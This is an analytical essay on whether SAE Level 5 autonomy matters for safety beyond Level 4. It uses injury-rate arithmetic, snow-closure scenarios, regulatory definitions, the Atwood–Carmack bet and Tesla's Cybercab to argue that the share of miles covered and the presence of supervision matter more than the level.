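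SAE International's Level 5 would require an American car to handle gravel roads and ordinary Denver snow, but not to drive on streambeds or in Bangalore. That is much harder than what Waymo does today, but modest enough that its benefits are worth working out.

### A lower rate on fewer miles

The number of injuries a fleet prevents depends on its injury rate and on how much of a country's driving it does. Suppose a Level 4 fleet has 80% fewer injuries per mile than human drivers but can drive only a fifth of all miles. If injuries are spread evenly over all miles, it prevents 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of them. A Level 5 fleet that has 40% fewer injuries per mile and drives every mile prevents 40%.

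About 2.4 million people were injured on American roads in 2023, which gives these totals:

| Fleet | Share of miles | Fewer injuries per mile | Share of all injuries prevented | People spared in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, narrow domain | 20% | 80% | 16% | 384,000 |
| Level 5 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 960,000 |
| Level 4, wide domain | 60% | 80% | 48% | 1,152,000 |

The Level 5 fleet has three times the narrow fleet's injury rate but prevents two and a half times as many injuries, so a regulator who compared only the rates would wrongly choose the narrow fleet.

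Injuries aren't spread evenly across roads. If the narrow fleet worked on city streets with twice the average injury rate, its fifth of the miles would contain 40% of all injuries, and it would prevent 32% of the total. To match the Level 5 fleet, it would have to cover the roads where half of all injuries happen.

In the last row of the table, a Level 4 fleet with a wide enough domain does better than the other two, which weakens the case for Level 5. Total benefit depends on the share of miles covered, and the level is a poor guide to that share because a Level 4 domain can be any size.

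For now, fleet size limits the benefit of driverless vehicles much more than their SAE level does. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, roughly 0.006% of American driving. It could grow a thousandfold, to about 6%, without leaving Level 4.

### Leaving the hard miles to people

A Level 4 service can close when conditions get difficult, and its customers may then drive themselves. Any injuries on those trips don't appear in the fleet's record.

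Suppose the people of a city travel 100 million miles by car, 10 million of them in snow. Human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles in clear weather and 4 in snow. Two companies run driverless cars that have 0.2 injury crashes per million miles in clear weather. One company suspends service in snow. The other keeps driving and has 2 injury crashes per million miles in snow.

| Company | Its own crash rate per million miles | Reduction against human drivers on the same miles | Crashes across all 100 million miles |
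|---|---|---|---|
| Closes in snow (Level 4) | 0.20 | 80% | 58 |
| Drives in snow (towards Level 5) | 0.38 | 71% | 38 |
| No driverless cars | – | – | 130 |

The company that closes when it snows has the better rate, even against a benchmark that matches its own miles. But its customers have 40 crashes driving themselves in the snow, so the city has 20 more crashes in total than with the other company.

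The result depends on what people do when the taxis stop. If they cancelled more than half of their snow trips, the city would be safer with the company that closes in snow. People often stay home in bad weather, but those who have to get to work would still drive. A threshold on injuries per mile gives a company no credit for taking on these trips, and may even discourage it from doing so, since hard miles raise its injury rate.

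### Earning the rate again

An SAE level doesn't measure harm per mile, but a company that moves towards Level 5 expands beyond the roads where it recorded its injury rate.

A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers needs about 4.3 million miles to show that it is safer, based on the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's cities. Showing this separately for snow takes the same number of miles in snow, so a fleet that does 2% of its driving in snow needs about 215 million miles in total. The total would be smaller if people crash more often in snow, as they probably do, because a difference would show up sooner. Showing a reduction in deaths would take far longer. Level 5 adds many conditions besides snow, including unpaved roads, mountain passes, fog and rural junctions without markings.

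No authority could therefore wait for statistical proof that a car is safe at Level 5. It would have to accept the claim mostly on engineering evidence, or let the company widen the car's domain a little at a time and check the record after each step. In the second case, the car would pass through many Level 4 domains, and reaching Level 5 would have no particular importance for safety. Evans similarly wrote that there might never be a first Level 4 or Level 5 car, or that there might be many different firsts.

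Floods, closed ramps and fire engines turn up even in places a company has already approved, and a car that could drive almost anywhere would probably handle them better. Broad ability can therefore make a car safer even within a limited domain, but a company could have cars with that ability and still keep its service at Level 4.

### People who can't drive the rest of the way

Whether a driverless car that runs on only a few roads is enough depends on who is travelling. When a reader wanted a car that goes everywhere, Templeton replied that a driverless taxi needn't replace every car. People could take one where it runs, and elsewhere call a human driver or hire a car and drive themselves. That works well for a city dweller with a driving licence.

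A Level 4 service works less well for people who can't drive. SAE International objects to companies calling a Level 4 city service "fully automated" because only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who can drive. A blind woman in Phoenix can take a Waymo to work, but she still needs somebody to drive her to her sister's house outside the service area.

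Jeff Farrah, who heads the industry's trade association, cited the needs of disabled people when he argued for federal legislation on driverless vehicles. His June 2025 evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, gives estimates that 25.5 million Americans have disabilities that limit their travel and that about 560,000 disabled people never leave home because of transport difficulties. These people live all over the country, while Level 4 services run only in parts of some cities, so the estimates indicate how many people something close to Level 5 might help. Some of them would still need a ramp or a person to help them to the door.

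Rural users have a similar problem, but Level 5 might not solve it. A company with a Level 5 car could still run its taxis only where it had enough customers to make a profit. People in remote places would gain most if they could buy such a car.

A buyer has more to lose from a limited domain than a taxi passenger, and most of all if the car has no steering wheel. *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes between vehicles that people can drive and vehicles that they can't, and combining that with the level shows where the limit hurts:

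| | Car with a steering wheel | Car without one |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | The owner drives the parts the system can't | The owner can't reach some destinations at all |
| Level 5 | The owner may drive, but never has to | The car can reach any destination |

Tesla has started selling the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It began carrying passengers in Austin in September, and they had no way to take control in an emergency (Fortune, 2026). In November Tesla invited selected customers to buy one for personal use (Moon, 2026, *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use*). It costs $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*), and it drives only where Tesla's taxi service already runs, in parts of Texas and Florida.

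If Tesla pauses its service in a flood, a taxi passenger loses a ride, but a Cybercab owner loses the use of a car. An owner who moves to Ohio, outside the service area, can't use the car at all. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and that the software to let owners do it isn't finished. The difference between Level 4 and Level 5 therefore matters a great deal to a Cybercab owner, although it affects the car's usefulness more than injuries.

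### Where laws draw the line

Most legislators and regulators put Levels 4 and 5 in the same class. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) reports that the US Department of Transportation used the term "highly automated vehicles" for Levels 3 to 5. SAE International notes that some state laws define "autonomous" as roughly Level 3 and above. Farrah, who defined autonomous vehicles for Congress as those capable of Levels 4 and 5, reported that 26 states had laws on deploying them by mid-2025.

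| Who | Where the line falls | Separates Level 4 from Level 5? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Level 3 and above | No |
| Some US state laws | Roughly Level 3 and above | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Above Level 2 | No |
| The American industry association | Level 4 and above | No |
| Great Britain | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally | No, it doesn't use the levels |

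Britain's Automated Vehicles Act departs furthest from the SAE levels. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene, so a private car with a self-driving feature for motorways and a driverless city taxi could both qualify.

Legislators have good reason to group the two levels, because traffic law places most duties on a driver and at both levels nobody in the car is driving. The authority can separately limit where the cars operate by naming the permitted roads in the permit, as California does. A company claiming Level 5 would gain nothing under San Francisco's proposed permits, since its cars would have to pass through the same stages as all others.

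American rules also depend on whether a car has ordinary controls, which is separate from its SAE level. Manufacturers used to need an exemption to leave out the steering wheel. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story* that a rule change in July removed this obstacle for taxis without steering wheels.

### A bet on Level 5

In 2022 the programmer Jeff Atwood announced a $10,000 bet with fellow programmer John Carmack in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, and its outcome could depend on the difference between Level 4 and Level 5. Carmack wins if completely autonomous cars that meet SAE Level 5 are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030, and Atwood wins if they are not. The money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

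They added their own definitions, which require the car to do all the driving in all conditions, "except in the case of natural disasters or emergencies", while the passenger only chooses a destination. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States.

Waymo already meets much of this in Phoenix and Los Angeles, both on that list. It fails the requirement to drive in "all conditions", though the exceptions make even that arguable. Atwood and Carmack could disagree about whether a street flood is a natural disaster, and a taxi that ran through every ordinary storm in Phoenix might satisfy their wording. SAE would still class that taxi as Level 4 if it couldn't drive to Tucson. The winner may therefore depend on whether they apply SAE's standard or their own summary of it.

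The terms of Carmack's bet include nothing about safety, so he would win with a car that drove everywhere but injured twice as many people per mile as human drivers do.

An earlier bet offer showed how easily people confuse automation levels with safety. On New Year's Eve 2020, comma.ai, George Hotz's driver-assistance company, offered Elon Musk a $10,000 bet that Tesla wouldn't have "level five" the next year, which it explained as no longer needing to pay attention at all. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot vs Openpilot* (2021), Musk responded with a claim about safety instead, saying that Tesla's system would work that year and be much safer than the average driver.

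comma.ai accepted those terms and proposed supervising a Tesla for a month as the test. A month's driving might come to 1,000 miles, over which a car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 99.85% chance of injuring nobody. The test could show how often the car needed help, but almost nothing about its injury rate.

Comma.ai's explanation of Level 5 was also wrong, because a passenger at Level 4 doesn't need to pay attention either. The mistake is common. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road in 2020 that needed no supervision, and a journalist quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks took that to mean Level 5. Many people who ask about Level 5 seem to want to know whether they can stop watching the road.

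### Supervised or driverless

Whether a person supervises the car matters more for safety than the difference between Levels 4 and 5. A supervised car's injury rate reflects the performance of both the car and the person, and it can change greatly without the person.

Suppose a driver-assistance system would have 10 injury crashes per million miles without supervision, and an attentive driver prevents 99% of them. The supervised car then has 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.49 for human drivers in Waymo's cities, so it looks 15 times safer. Without the attentive driver, it would have almost seven times as many injury crashes per mile as those human drivers.

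The driver's attention matters just as much while the driver is still there. If it slips and the driver prevents only 80 of every 100 crashes, the rate rises to 2 per million, worse than ordinary driving. Templeton worried in 2016 that the better such a system gets, the more it tempts people to stop watching. Some Tesla owners now use the company's system for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), though it is still Level 2 and the driver is responsible throughout.

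Tesla also advertises the system to older people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points out that the 93-year-old in one advertisement must watch the road, and that the drivers who most need the system may be the least able to supervise it. A Level 4 taxi that operated only in her town would help such a driver more than a car that could go anywhere but needed her to supervise it.

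The move from Level 4 to Level 5 is more gradual. A company can add one district or one kind of weather at a time, and its record on the old roads remains valid. New roads can still be dangerous, as Waymo found with freeway construction zones, but a fault there doesn't raise the injury rate elsewhere.

Product names can obscure the difference. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. Tesla still sells it in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

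A driverless car isn't automatically safer than a supervised one, and Cruise's record shows that removing the driver can go badly. That is a reason to pay attention when the driver is removed, because a company most needs to show new evidence then. It is also hard to say exactly when supervision ends. Level 3 keeps a person only as a backup, and according to Templeton, Google concluded from its own trials in 2013 that this wasn't safe. Remote staff can also play a part in supervision. A workable test is whether the car would still be safe if no person were watching it at that moment.

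The SAE level doesn't reliably show whether a car still needs a human driver, because a Level 4 test car keeps its label even with a safety driver. Evans counted the test cars of 2018 as Level 2, or Level 3 at best, because they needed a driver. His usage breaks the standard's rules, but it gives people on the street more information.

The SAE level can also affect what safety data the public sees. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area carry safety drivers, while some of its taxis elsewhere don't. In *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Lambert (2026) attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data that the state requires for systems above Level 2. If he is right, staying at Level 2 in California has kept the public from seeing the evidence for an injury rate.

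### Alternatives to the levels

Templeton would drop the levels. He proposes calling any car that can drive without supervision a self-driving car, and classifying these cars by the roads and conditions they can handle. This puts the useful information first. But there are so many possible combinations of road, speed, weather, light and place that one company's list would be hard to compare with another's unless a regulator imposed common categories.

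Evans suggests thinking in terms of journeys. A passenger would enter a destination, and the car would show whether she could sleep all the way or would have to drive part of it. The answer might change from one day to the next. He concedes that a few questions would still need a yes or no, such as whether she may go to sleep in the back.

On any single trip that both can complete, a passenger couldn't tell a Level 4 car from a Level 5 car. *Driving Automation Definitions* sorts trips by what the person has to do: she must drive all the way, she may have to take over to stay safe, she may have to take over only to reach her destination, she may drive but doesn't have to, or she can't drive. A ride across Austin in a Cybercab is in the last group, and the same ride in a Level 5 car without controls would be too.

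The SAE classification is useful to passengers but weak for regulators, because it includes no injury rate or list of roads. Regulators would do better with Templeton's approach and a crash record for each kind of road. SAE comes close to this by stating the operating domain beside the level, but companies and journalists usually quote only the level.

### Level 5 in late 2026

Nobody offers a Level 5 vehicle. Engadget reports that, according to NHTSA, consumers cannot buy a vehicle with this technology, and that there is no reliable date for its arrival. Waymo still operates within set limits. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* tells passengers to enter a destination inside the displayed service area, so the Cybercab is limited too.

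Elon Musk has made the only prominent promise of Level 5 driving. On 3 December he told Tesla's shareholders he was 99% confident that its driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). That goes beyond Level 5, which SAE requires only within one region of the world. Ehsan describes the claim as Musk's personal forecast, separate from company guidance and regulatory approval.

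Tesla's operations give little support for Musk's forecast. In October its taxi service ran in six American metropolitan areas, mostly on small patches of each, and largely avoided highways. Its system had approval in nine EU countries, but only with a supervising driver. Musk was much more cautious minutes after making the forecast, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. He said Tesla was being slow to sell the car because it has no controls, and that letting owners move stuck cars over the internet would be dangerous.

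Level 5 could arrive sooner than the sceptics expect. Templeton thought it would probably need human-level AI, which seemed much further off in 2016 than it does now. Better software might let a company quickly expand where its vehicles drive, but the company would still have to show, road by road, that the injury rate stayed low.

Tesla's more detailed plan is for a Level 4 service. On an earnings call in October, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving would come to customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would add their cars to the taxi fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive themselves only in the areas where that fleet already runs.
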